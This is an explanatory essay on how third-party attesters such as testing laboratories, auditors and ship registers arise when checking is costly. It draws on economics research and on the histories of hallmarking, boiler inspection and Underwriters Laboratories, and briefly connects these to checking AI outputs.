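# Trusted third parties as attesters: how certification and auditing arise when checking is costly, and what this means for trust in AI outputs

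## What an attester does

An attester is a third party that checks a claim and states the result for other people to rely on. Laboratories do this for electrical goods, accounting firms for company accounts and credit rating agencies for bonds. Economists and legal scholars have studied attesters for decades, mostly to find out when markets produce them and why they fail as often as they do. The same questions now come up about AI systems, whose outputs people often cannot check themselves.

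The manager of a small office wants to buy a coffee machine. She can see its size and price and read the manufacturer's claim that it is safe, but she doesn't have the instruments or training to check whether the insulation inside will hold or whether the metal casing could become live. So she looks for a safety mark. If she finds one from a laboratory she has heard of, she buys the machine without checking further.

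The manufacturer is the subject, because its safety claim is being checked, though "subject" can also mean the machine itself. The laboratory is the attester. The manager is a relying party, because she acts on the laboratory's statement without repeating the check. Her colleagues are relying parties too, although they chose neither the machine nor the laboratory.

In the United States, the law may require the manager to use equipment that carries the mark. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many kinds of electrical equipment used at work to be approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a private organisation that OSHA has found fit to test and certify products. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the number of product types as 39. The legal duty falls on employers because OSHA has no authority over manufacturers. Manufacturers pay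 for certification because their customers need it.

### Checking by the seller, the buyer and a third party

Anyone with the right equipment could check the wiring. If the manufacturer does it on the production line, that is a first-party check in the terms of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for this field. If a hotel chain ordering five thousand machines sends its own engineer, that is a second-party check. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

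Whether an attester is a first, second or third party depends on control and interest, not on who does the physical work. An outside consultant who carries out internal audits under a company's control is doing first-party work. An external firm that inspects a supplier for a purchaser is doing second-party work. ISO/IEC also counts consumer groups and product regulators as second parties, because they represent users. The definition of a third party includes nothing about payment. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority, and the definitions leave open whether a fee can amount to control. OSHA requires laboratories to have "complete independence" from manufacturers and sellers, and also advises manufacturers to ask the laboratories for a price quotation.

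These distinctions matter to the manager because two marks on the same machine can have different origins. The letters CE, which many products must carry to be sold in Europe, are a statement by the manufacturer. The European Union's *CE marking*, a guidance page for businesses, explains that no central EU body grants permission to use them. Where the law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can apply them without anyone outside the company examining the product. For higher-risk goods such as medical devices, the law typically requires assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, whose four-digit number must then appear beside the letters. Buyers can tell the two cases apart by this number, though probably few know about it.

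A manufacturer's own statement still offers some assurance, because national authorities may ask for the technical documentation at any time after the product goes on sale, and the manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years. But OSHA does not accept the CE mark in place of a recognised laboratory's mark.

### From the test bench to the mark

The laboratory starts with a standard, the written criteria it will check the machine against. It usually uses criteria written by others. OSHA writes no product test standards, and many come from private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute. The laboratory then obtains samples and tests them. This is verification, which means gathering evidence to establish whether a claim is true.

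ISO/IEC uses "verification" more narrowly, for claims about things that have already happened, and uses "validation" for claims about a future use. A laboratory can verify that a sample machine passed an insulation test in March. The claim that the machine will stay safe for ten years in a damp kitchen is a prediction, and the test supports it only to the extent that the test conditions resemble those in the kitchen.

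Next, somebody reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the machine meets the standard. The attestation, a statement of what the verification showed, comes only after that decision. A third party's attestation about a product, system or organisation is called certification, while ISO/IEC calls the manufacturer's own attestation a declaration. There is no term for a buyer's attestation, presumably because a satisfied buyer has nobody else to convince. The laboratory then lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's registered mark on the machine. OSHA explains that each laboratory uses its own mark, so there is no single government mark to look for.

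An attestation's scope is what the attester checked, when, and under which conditions. The manager cannot tell from an electrical safety mark how long the pump will last. The mark also comes with no promise of compensation because, according to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself create any legal guarantee.

The attester's work continues after the mark is in place, because the coffee machines being sold are not the same units that were tested. OSHA requires its laboratories to inspect production, and an attester that finds the product no longer meets the standard can suspend or withdraw its statement. This later work may include an audit, a systematic examination of records, systems or practices against stated criteria, which ends in a report or an opinion. An auditor at the coffee machine factory might check the production records to see whether the company still uses the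 insulation it submitted for testing. The criteria must be set before the audit begins, since they determine what information the auditor needs to collect.

An attester, such as a laboratory, can itself be checked through accreditation, a formal finding that it is competent and impartial. OSHA's recognition of laboratories serves much the same purpose.

One organisation often fills several of these positions. According to the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett in *Intermediaries Revisited*, Underwriters Laboratories, the leading American product safety certifier, had developed more than 1,300 safety standards and in 2009 tested almost 90,000 products. Barnett's use of "certifier" includes accreditors but not bodies that only write standards. Credit rating agencies also grade bonds on scales they design themselves. For ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, separate organisations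 write the standard and certify against it. ISO writes it, and profit-making firms, including the four largest accounting firms, sell the certification (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022, *Certification Design with Common Values*).

### What a buyer can judge, and when

The manager can judge the colour and size of the coffee machine before she pays. Economists call these search qualities. She learns how the coffee tastes and how noisy the pump is by using the machine, so these are experience qualities. Phillip Nelson introduced this classification in 1970. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after normal use. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation was right only if the organ was diseased, and a patient who recovers well cannot tell whether it was.

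Wiring comes close to this, though it is not a pure case, because users can discover bad insulation, but only late and when the machine injures someone with a shock. A year of use without incident is very little evidence that a machine is well insulated, since most badly insulated machines would also run that long without shocking anyone.

A buyer needs no help judging search qualities. She can judge experience qualities by trying a product, and she can refuse to buy it again, which gives sellers who depend on repeat customers a reason not to cheat her. This incentive fails for credence qualities because a cheated customer does not know she was cheated. Buyers therefore need attesters most for credence qualities.

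The term has since acquired two uses, which Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, the buyer does not know what she needs, and the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the remedy, as doctors and garages do. In the second, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. Organic food is the standard example, and the coffee machine is another. Most of the research concerns the first kind, so its results may not all apply to the second.

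That research does show that sellers take advantage. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment that they and their colleagues ran in Athens, in which undercover passengers took taxis in groups of three, from the same stand to the same destination at almost the same time. One passenger named the destination in Greek, another did so in Greek but added that he did not know the city, and the third gave the same explanation in English. Across 348 rides, drivers cheated passengers in the ways they thought each could not check. They took both kinds of stranger on longer routes than the apparent locals, with detours of roughly 5% on an average trip of 13 kilometres. They overcharged the English speakers on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%, probably because taxi tariffs are the same all over Greece and a Greek visitor could be expected to know them.

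Still, on 77% of rides the foreigner paid the correct fare for the route, even though the driver would never see him again and would have kept any extra money. A buyer's ignorance tempts sellers to cheat, and many resist, but a passenger cannot tell whether her driver is one of them.

Observational evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors and their families may differ from other people in other ways that affect whether they have surgery. The taxi experiment avoids this problem because the researchers varied only what the passengers said.

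A market for credence goods may not need an attester. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model in which sellers deal honestly without an outsider if three conditions hold. The customers must be alike. Diagnosis and repair must be so much cheaper together that nobody goes elsewhere after the diagnosis. And either the customer can verify what the seller did, or the law makes the seller liable for a repair that fails to solve the problem. In Chiu and Karni's model (2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*), two repair shops compete, customers differ in their patience and in what a second opinion costs them, and no equilibrium is free of fraud. The two results are compatible because the first two conditions fail in Chiu and Karni's model, as they usually do with real customers.

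The third condition is the one relevant to attesters. Verifying what the seller did and holding the seller liable both require someone who can establish the facts, and often the buyer cannot. A mechanic can prove that he replaced a part by handing over the old one, but Kerschbamer and Sutter note that the old part might have come from another car. A patient cannot check what is in an infusion. An attester with the right equipment can establish the facts for many buyers at once.

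Much of what AI systems produce is also hard to check. A language model can summarise a two-hundred-page contract in moments, but somebody has to read the contract to find out whether the summary omits an important clause. A person who relies on a machine translation from a language she does not know may never learn that it was wrong. The problem is mild for answers that are easy to confirm once they exist, such as the factors of a large number. For other claims, the effort needed to produce them has fallen much faster than the effort needed to check them.

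### Finding the fault and reporting it

Hiring an attester does not fully solve the buyer's problem, because she must now judge the attester. The manager who could not test the coffee machine's wiring cannot watch the laboratory test it either. The laboratory's diligence is also a credence quality, since a careless laboratory's mark looks the same as a careful one's. She therefore has to rely on the laboratory's competence and honesty without being able to observe either. Competence is whether the laboratory can find a fault, and honesty is whether it has reason to report one that the manufacturer would prefer to keep quiet.

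Research on financial auditing has a compact way of putting this. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. By the ordinary rules of probability it splits into two factors:

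P(discovers and reports) = P(discovers) × P(reports, given that it has discovered)

Suppose that one laboratory finds 95% of dangerous faults but reports only 60% of those it finds, while another finds 60% and reports 95% of them. (The numbers are invented.) Both report 57% of the faults, so the manager cannot tell them apart, but the first needs to be more candid and the second needs better instruments. Money spent on a laboratory's stronger factor would be largely wasted. Perfect instruments would raise the first laboratory only to 60%, because it would still conceal two in five of the faults it found, and perfect candour would raise the second only to 60%, because it cannot report faults it has not found.

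The conditions for official recognition follow the same division. OSHA requires the capability to test and, separately, independence from those who make, sell and use the products. ISO/IEC's definition of accreditation lists competence and impartiality as distinct findings. DeAngelo's measure, however, doesn't count sound products that an attester wrongly rejects. A laboratory that failed every machine would be useless, even though it would let no dangerous ones through.

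The two factors are also less separate than the formula suggests. An attester that would rather not report faults can avoid finding them by testing fewer samples or asking fewer questions, and the result will look like ordinary incompetence. Barnett argues that established certifiers have an ongoing reason to cut back on checking in this way. A rival needs years to build a reputation, and users face costs in switching to it, so a dominant certifier can let its quality fall almost to the point where users would leave. On this account, weak detection results partly from incentives, so better instruments alone would not fix it.

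## Why one check can replace many

Even an attester with imperfect instruments and mixed motives can be worth paying for, because many people can share the cost of its check. Suppose 1,000 offices want to buy the same model of coffee machine, and each would have to pay an electrician $200 to test the wiring. (These figures are invented.) Together they would spend $200,000 to learn the same fact. If a laboratory instead tested the model once for $20,000, and each office spent perhaps a dollar's worth of time looking for the laboratory's mark, the total would be $21,000.

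In general, let n relying parties each spend c on their own check, or let an attester spend C once while each relying party spends k on reading the result. Attestation is cheaper when

C + nk < nc, which is the same as n > C / (c − k).

The laboratory becomes cheaper at 101 buyers, since $20,000 divided by $199 is about 100.5. It costs each buyer $21 if there are 1,000 buyers and $1.20 if there are 100,000, and most of that $1.20 is reading time. If the certificate for a widely used product takes an hour to understand, reading it can therefore cost buyers far more in total than the test. Auriol and Schilizzi (2003), in *Quality Signaling through Certification*, conclude from these increasing returns to scale that an independent body is better placed to certify.

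Offices that rely on the same check also share its mistakes. If 1,000 electricians each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous fault in the design, about 50 offices will wrongly believe their machine is safe. If one laboratory has the same 5% chance, usually no office is misled, but one time in twenty all 1,000 are. The average number of misled offices is the same, but the worst case is much worse with a single laboratory.

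The $179,000 saving is also somewhat artificial. Few offices would pay $200 to test a coffee machine that may have cost less than that, so without a laboratory, usually nobody checks.

### When nobody checks

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses used cars to show what can happen when owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. In the example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so for every car there is a price at which both would gain from a sale.

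At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to pay more than 0.75. At that price the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to buyers, always less than the price. No car sells, although trade would have created an average gain of half a unit per car if buyers could have seen the quality and had enough money.

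Such a complete collapse depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what the owners did, cars would sell despite the buyers' ignorance. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a milder case with only good cars and "lemons", cars that keep breaking down. Buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a lemon, while owners want at least $1,600 and $800. Both kinds sell as long as lemons make up no more than 40% of the cars. At 50%, a buyer will offer at most $1,500 for a car of unknown quality, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons sell. Real markets are probably closer to this than to a total collapse.

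Akerlof's evidence was suggestive at best. In a 1956 survey of American families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. Insurers' fear that a high price would attract mostly sick buyers could explain the drop, but so could retirement, at least in large part, because the most common form of medical insurance was the group policy, which mainly covered people healthy enough to hold a job.

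Owners of good cars lose most when nobody checks, so they would gain most from proof. If a car's quality is 1.8, a buyer who was sure of it would pay up to 2.7, and anyone able to certify the car could charge part of the 0.9 difference. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) examined this possibility for sellers of better-than-average products who would otherwise leave the market. *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010) describes Viscusi's paper as the first formal demonstration that an outside certifier could profit in a market like Akerlof's.

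### Why the seller usually pays

Buyers would benefit from the certificate too. No single office will pay the laboratory's $20,000 fee to save itself $200, but 1,000 offices could cover it with $20 each. However, managers who contribute nothing can see the same mark on the machine, so each has a reason to free ride by waiting for the others to pay.

An office that did pay might try to recover the money by selling the result, but information is awkward to sell. Autor points out that an extra person can know it at no extra cost, that it doesn't wear out, and that a seller can't offer a sample without giving some of it away. The first customer for the laboratory's report could pass it on to the other 998 offices.

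The manufacturer avoids this problem because every buyer already pays it. It can spend $20,000 on the test and add $20 to the price of each machine. It also wants as many people as possible to see the result, whereas anyone selling the report would have to keep it from spreading.

Stahl and Strausz argue that the seller should pay for the check even when there is only one buyer and therefore no free riding. In their model, a buyer orders a check to catch a seller who is passing off poor goods as good ones. If she always checked, such sellers would stop pretending and her checks would waste money, but if she never checked, they would all pretend. So she checks some of the time, and they cheat some of the time. As a result, some checks are spent on poor goods, and some poor goods remain unsold even though the buyer would have taken them at a lower price. When the seller orders the check instead,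 only sellers of good products order one, and poor products sell unchecked at a low price.

In the model, certifiers paid by buyers earn most when buyers are most unsure whether a seller is cheating, so their most profitable fee is one that keeps this uncertainty high. However, Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier detects quality perfectly and can't be bribed, and the second assumption is harder to accept when the seller pays.

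### How certificates spread from the top down

Once the best sellers have certificates, buyers think less of sellers without them. Autor illustrates this with a market for paintings. The paintings' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and each painting is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Autor first assumes that an appraisal is free and reveals a painting's true value.

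Suppose that at first only owners who value their paintings at $75,000 or more have them appraised. The average painting without an appraisal is then worth $37,500 to its owner, so buyers will pay at most $56,250 for one. Now everyone whose painting is worth more than $56,250 also wants an appraisal, and the price of the rest falls to about $42,200. This continues until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get an appraisal.

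Sellers disclose what they know without being forced to, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unravelling, and Asseyer and Weksler trace it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, among others.

A fee stops the process partway. If the appraisal costs $5,000, an owner who values her painting at V gains from selling it with an appraisal only if 1.5V − 5,000 is at least V, so V must be at least $10,000. Owners of cheaper paintings don't get appraisals, and their paintings form a small lemons market in which nothing sells. Still, nine in ten paintings sell, at an average gain of $22,500 after the fee. Together, these sales achieve 81% of the gains that free and perfect knowledge would make possible, compared with none in the market without appraisals.

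Unravelling also stops if some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods. A seller with a bad result can then hide it and pass for a seller who has none, as Dye showed in 1985. Asseyer and Weksler find that a profit-maximizing certifier may create this situation by setting a fee that only some sellers pay.

Buyers must also notice that a certificate is missing and know that the seller could have obtained one. A manager who has never heard of safety marks won't think less of a coffee machine without one, so skipping the test doesn't hurt its maker's chances of selling to her.

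### Checking only when the news is bad

Sharing a check saves money, and so does checking less often. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied two people, such as an investor and the owner of a firm. The owner sees what the firm's project has earned, but the investor finds out only if someone pays for verification, such as an audit. Before the project starts, they agree on when to check and how much the owner will hand over in each case.

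When there is no check, the payment must be a fixed sum, because if it depended on earnings, the owner would report whatever figure led to the smallest payment. The owner must also have a reason to ask for a check when the agreement requires one, so what he pays after a check, plus the cost of the check, must be less than the fixed sum. Townsend proved that, under certain conditions, the best agreement of this kind requires a check only when earnings fall below some level.

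The result looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and nobody examines his books unless he says he can't pay. If that happens with one loan in five, a $200 check costs an average of $40 per loan.

Random checks can reduce the amount of checking further. If a liar who is caught loses enough, the investor can verify only some of the bad reports, and the owner will still do best by telling the truth. Townsend acknowledged that this was a serious criticism of his explanation of debt, in which a bad report always leads to a check. He noted that tax authorities and bank inspectors choose whom to check partly at random.

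Townsend's basic model has no third party, and only one investor needs to know the truth. With thousands of investors, each would have to pay for a check or trust someone else's.

### Paying one person to monitor for everyone

*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) simplifies Diamond's 1984 model of why banks exist. A borrower needs $1 million for a project, and 10,000 lenders have $100 each. The project will return $1.4 million with a probability of 80% and $1 million otherwise, and only the borrower will see which. A lender can monitor the borrower to find out, but this costs $200. If every lender did so, they would spend $2 million in total, twice the size of the loan.

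Without monitoring, the lenders have to rely on the threat of shutting the project down if the borrower pays less than he owes. For simplicity, Diamond assumes that a shutdown destroys the project's full return. One time in five the project returns only $1 million, the borrower can't pay in full, and the lenders get nothing. To earn the 5% they require on average, they have to charge 31.25% interest. A lender who could see the true return would accept the $1 million instead of destroying it. Monitoring would therefore save $200,000 on average, an amount Diamond calls S.

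So the lenders might ask one banker to monitor on behalf of them all. This costs only $200, but they can't see whether she does it or what she finds. In his Nobel lecture, Diamond (2022), in *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, imagines the banker and the borrower agreeing to report the lower return whatever the project earned. If D is the cost of giving the banker a reason to be honest, delegation is worthwhile when

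K + D ≤ min(S, mK).

Using one monitor makes sense only if her monitoring and the measures that keep her honest together cost no more than either going without monitoring or having everyone monitor.

With a single loan, delegation fails this test. The lenders can only influence the banker by threatening to close her bank if she pays them too little. When the project returns $1 million, she can't pay them their 5%, however honest she is. So the bank fails exactly as often as the borrower would have, and the lenders gain nothing from delegating.

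If the banker instead lends to two borrowers whose fortunes are unrelated, both do badly only 4% of the time. When just one does badly, the profit on the other loan covers the shortfall, so she can keep her promises 96% of the time. Diamond calculates that she can now charge borrowers 18.875% instead of 31.25%. At that rate, monitoring earns her enough extra profit that she is willing to do it.

D has two parts in this example. The bank fails 4% of the time, which destroys $40,000 per loan on average, and the banker must expect about $61,000 per loan in profit beyond her monitoring cost. (Diamond's total is $140,800, but it adds the failure cost of two loans to the profit on one.) K + D is therefore about $101,000, roughly half of what monitoring saves. Only the failure cost is waste, since the banker keeps the profit, but borrowers bear both.

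As the number of loans grows, D shrinks towards zero. Good and bad luck even out across hundreds of unrelated borrowers, so a banker who has monitored properly can almost always pay her depositors. If she can't, she has almost certainly neglected her work, so depositors can judge her by whether she pays, without inspecting her. In the limit, borrowers would pay an average of 5.02%, which is the lenders' 5% plus the cost of one check.

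Diamond considers this limit too optimistic, because borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), explaining his economics prize, describes two remedies that follow from his model. A bank should hedge the risks that affect all its loans, and it should hold some of its owners' money as a buffer against those it can't hedge. But too large a buffer would weaken the fear of failure that makes the banker monitor carefully.

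A bank is not quite an attester, because its depositors rely on its promise to pay them and never see a report on any borrower. Still, some of the reasoning applies to a laboratory that certifies thousands of products. One dangerous machine might be bad luck, but dozens would be evidence of careless testing. This keeps the laboratory honest only if people find out about the failures and it loses business as a result. Certifying many products also gives no protection if the laboratory used the same flawed test on all of them, because they can all fail together.

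### Doing without an attester

The manager buying a coffee machine has other protections besides the safety mark, and for some of her worries they work better. A warranty, for example, protects her against an unreliable pump without anyone having to test it in advance. If the pump breaks in the first year, she will know, and a replacement makes up for most of the loss. The warranty is also some evidence of quality, because it costs a maker of unreliable machines more than a maker of reliable ones. It does much less about bad insulation, because a refund is poor compensation for an electric shock, and no warranty is worth anything if the seller has gone out of business.

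She can judge the taste of the coffee by its brand. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets customers retaliate for poor quality by no longer buying anything that carries it. He also noted that American chain restaurants were mostly on highways between cities, where few customers were local. The chains served a better hamburger than the average local restaurant, though people who knew the area could usually find somewhere they preferred. A brand can work better than an attester for experience qualities such as taste, but it protects buyers only weakly on credence qualities.

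Repeat dealing needs no standard or fee, and it will often be enough for two firms that trade every week. But the knowledge it produces is hard to pass on. Akerlof reported that village moneylenders in India charged 15%, 25% or even 50% when the large city banks had prime rates of 6% to 10%. An outsider who borrowed in the city to lend in the village would have attracted the worst risks, because he didn't know the borrowers. The moneylender could charge such high rates because he was the only lender who knew the villagers.

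Legal liability resembles Townsend's loan in that nobody investigates until something has gone wrong. It is cheaper than certification when harm is rare, easy to trace to its cause, and small enough for the seller to pay for. If a court would need an expert to establish what happened, a lawsuit still involves the cost of checking. A seller with few assets also has little to lose from a large claim.

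A middleman who inspects goods and then buys them risks his own money on his judgement, which an attester normally doesn't. Akerlof thought that merchants who could identify good used cars and guarantee them might earn as much as the whole gap between what owners would accept and what buyers would pay. Stahl and Strausz cite a 1993 model by Biglaiser in which an expert improves a market by taking possession of the goods and reselling them. This arrangement suits used cars and paintings, because each item needs its own inspection and has only one buyer, so the cost of inspecting it can't be shared. But it would be wasteful for every shop that sold a mass-produced coffee machine to run its own electrical laboratory.

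### When an attester is likely to appear

Attesters have the clearest advantage when many strangers buy a product and care about its credence qualities, which buyers can't readily judge even after using it. Even then, an attester is unlikely to emerge unless many parties would rely on its result, they share a criterion, the result stays valid over time, someone pays for the check, and there is reason to believe the attester's report.

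The 1,000 offices can all rely on one test only if they want to know the same thing. If they split into twenty groups of 50, each with its own idea of a safe machine and its own $20,000 test, no group has the 101 buyers needed for a test to cost less than hiring electricians. A common standard can therefore be very valuable even if it suits nobody perfectly.

The result must also stay true for long enough to be useful. If the offices buy their machines over the course of a year and the manufacturer changes the design every month, the laboratory has to run its test twelve times, for a total of $241,000, which is more than the separate checks would cost. The quality of fresh fruit can also change between shipment and delivery. *Quality Inspection, Adverse Selection and Trade in Perishable Commodities* (Dimitri and Lichtenberg, 2002) describes two kinds of third-party inspection that appeared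 in the United States as national markets in fruit and vegetables developed. Inspectors certified some produce in advance and verified the quality of the rest afterwards. An inspection on arrival deals with spoilage, but it has to be repeated for every shipment, so fewer people share its cost.

Sometimes nobody will pay for a certificate even though it is worth more than it costs. If buyers will pay only $10 extra for a certified machine, 1,000 sales bring in an extra $10,000, and the manufacturer won't spend $20,000 on the test. The law can require certification in such cases, as OSHA's rules do for electrical equipment used at work.

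Finally, relying parties must be able to believe the attester without investigating it. If each of the 1,000 managers spent $180 checking the laboratory, the entire saving would disappear. The attester's reputation can spare them that expense, but reputation seems to favour having few attesters. Stahl and Strausz cite an earlier result of Strausz's that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning a service that a single firm can provide most cheaply. Akerlof warned in 1970 that institutions built to cope with uncertain quality can concentrate power, with harmful effects.

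## Product testing: how insurers and buyers came to rely on laboratories

Ordinary buyers have rarely paid for the first check on a product. In medieval England, the king ordered a guild to carry one out. Later, insurers often paid, because they lost money when a ship sank or a building burned.

### Hallmarks and ship registers

Hallmarking, the stamping of gold and silver to certify its purity, began with the law. Assay Office London's *History of Hallmarking* dates the first attempt to 1238, when Henry III told London's mayor and aldermen to choose six goldsmiths to supervise the craft. A statute of 1300 required the guild's guardians to go from shop to shop, testing silver and stamping it with a leopard's head if it was at least 92.5% pure, and barred makers from letting any silver vessel go without the stamp.

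The leopard's head did not show who was responsible for a substandard piece, so from 1363 each goldsmith had to add his own mark. A law of 1478 made the guild, the Goldsmiths' Company, liable if its warden stamped substandard metal. The Company responded by hiring a permanent assayer and adding a letter that changed every year to show which warden had been in charge. Forgery persisted, and in 1757 Parliament made it punishable by death. But the assayers tested every piece, so a buyer didn't have to rely on a test of a different one.

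No law required ship classification when it began in 1760, when a group of marine insurers who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to record the condition of ships. Until then, an insurer setting a premium had to examine the ship himself or rely on second-hand reports. The society's surveyors graded hulls with the letters A, E, I, O and U and equipment with the numbers 1 to 4, so the best ships were "A1".

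According to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, the society paid its surveyors from subscriptions to its annual book and charged shipbuilders nothing to include their ships. Because the money came from readers, the society had to keep other people from reading for free, so it fined subscribers who showed the book to outsiders.

The University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* describes what happened when shipowners stopped trusting a register run by underwriters. New rules in 1797 let a ship built in London stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. Shipowners started a rival register in 1799. By 1833 the two registers had 163 and 75 subscribers, and both were nearly out of money. They merged the next year under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, and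 the new register attracted 721 subscribers.

The Oxford study concludes that competition had made classification less accurate, but its figures show only that sales fell. Sales may also have recovered because the price dropped. The underwriters had raised their price to ten guineas in 1829, and the merged register charged most subscribers three. A single register could charge less because it didn't duplicate the surveys, which fits Strausz's argument that honest certification is a natural monopoly.

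The merged register also tried to keep its surveyors honest. It paid those in the ports £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled city worker earned about £50. It barred them from investing in ships they inspected and often moved them between ports so that they wouldn't become too friendly with local builders.

Parliament later turned several of the register's rules into law. In 1864 it required ships' cables to be tested to the register's specifications, and in 1890 it adopted the register's limit on how heavily a ship could be loaded. The register had enforced that limit since 1874 by threatening to remove ships from its book. When the owners of one steamer sued over a suspended classification in 1878, the judge ruled against them and said that the register's chief duty was to the public who relied on its classifications.

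### Inspecting boilers

Steam boiler inspection began with a legal requirement on American rivers and with private demand on land. In 1838, Congress required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year. The inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid for each visit, and the law gave no criteria for the inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that many of these inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and finds no measurable effect of the law on explosions.

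A second law, in 1852, moved the cost of inspection from the owners to the government. It also required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew after the law with a projection from earlier years. The actual number was less than a quarter of the projection in 1853 and a little under 60% of it in 1860.

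The change in who paid the inspectors may have helped, but the 1852 law also introduced the pressure test, required safety valves and let inspectors license engineers, and the effects can't be separated using the figures. Explosions per mile had also been falling for decades before 1852, as boilers improved and crews learned to run them.

On land, factory owners and insurers acted first. After a bad explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers, but it offered no compensation if one blew up. Another English company added insurance in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB) brought the combination to the United States in 1866. HSB says that in the 1850s American boilers were exploding almost once every four days. Its founders thought insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee that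 the inspection was good.

The boiler insurer's guarantee was credible because the insurer lost money if its inspector missed a crack. *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, an 1869 report in Scientific American, describes a damaged boiler in Providence that the insurer paid to repair. It was one of 2,500 boilers in the insurer's care.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reviewed the business fifty years after Hartford's founding. Inspection took about half of all premium income. A table for 1915 lists 178,992 defects found in boilers, 22,077 of them dangerous. Fitch thought that finding and correcting such defects had probably prevented some disastrous explosions. That seems likely, though nobody knows how many of the dangerous defects would have caused one.

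No American state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908, ASME published a code in 1915, and most states later made ASME's code law. Private inspectors kept their jobs under these laws. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' draft of *522 CMR*, the state's boiler rules, defines an authorised inspector as an employee of an authorised insurance company who also holds a state certificate.

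### How Underwriters Laboratories began

Electricity gave fire insurers a similar problem. The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago had miles of new wiring behind flammable walls of plaster and jute, and insurers considered refusing to insure the fair. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to inspect the wiring. They agreed to cover the fair partly because of his inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

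Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. Its first official report was on asbestos paper that supposedly neither burned nor absorbed moisture. Merrill found that it was fireproof but rejected the claim about moisture. In 1895 he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

Private demand for the laboratory's approval came before any legal requirement. Insurers wanted to know which equipment was likely to cause fires, and manufacturers wanted insurers to accept their products. The laboratory began putting labels on individual products in 1906, and by 1923 it was issuing fifty million a month.

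In 1917, with manufacturers already paying for the tests, the laboratory separated financially from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association that had supported it. A Board official had worried about being drawn into manufacturers' lawsuits over test results, while Merrill wanted to free the laboratory from what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. Income from the manufacturers whose products it judged thus made the laboratory more independent of the insurers who relied on its findings.

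As a safeguard, manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed. About half passed, which is some evidence that the laboratory was willing to disappoint its customers. But manufacturers could often make small changes to a failed product and pay for another test, so probably well under half of products never gained approval.

### Certifying a coffee machine

The process today has much the same stages as it did a century ago. Suppose the maker of the office coffee machine applies to UL Solutions, the company that now does Underwriters Laboratories' commercial testing. The maker describes the machine and its parts, and UL Solutions assigns the project to engineers who handle that kind of product. UL Solutions' *Product Submittal Process FAQ* advises applicants to stay in close contact at this stage, since a misunderstanding about the design could lead to the wrong tests.

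The engineers then decide which standard applies and how many samples they need. UL Solutions' *Preparing your product safety certification evaluation* explains that most projects involve tests for safety, electromagnetic compatibility, or both. (A machine is electromagnetically compatible if it neither disturbs nearby equipment nor is easily disturbed by it.) The standard for a coffee machine might require the engineers to run it without water to see whether it overheats, and to measure how much current reaches the metal casing. An early Underwriters Laboratories engineer described the general approach as "we give it hell", and the tests may destroy some of the samples.

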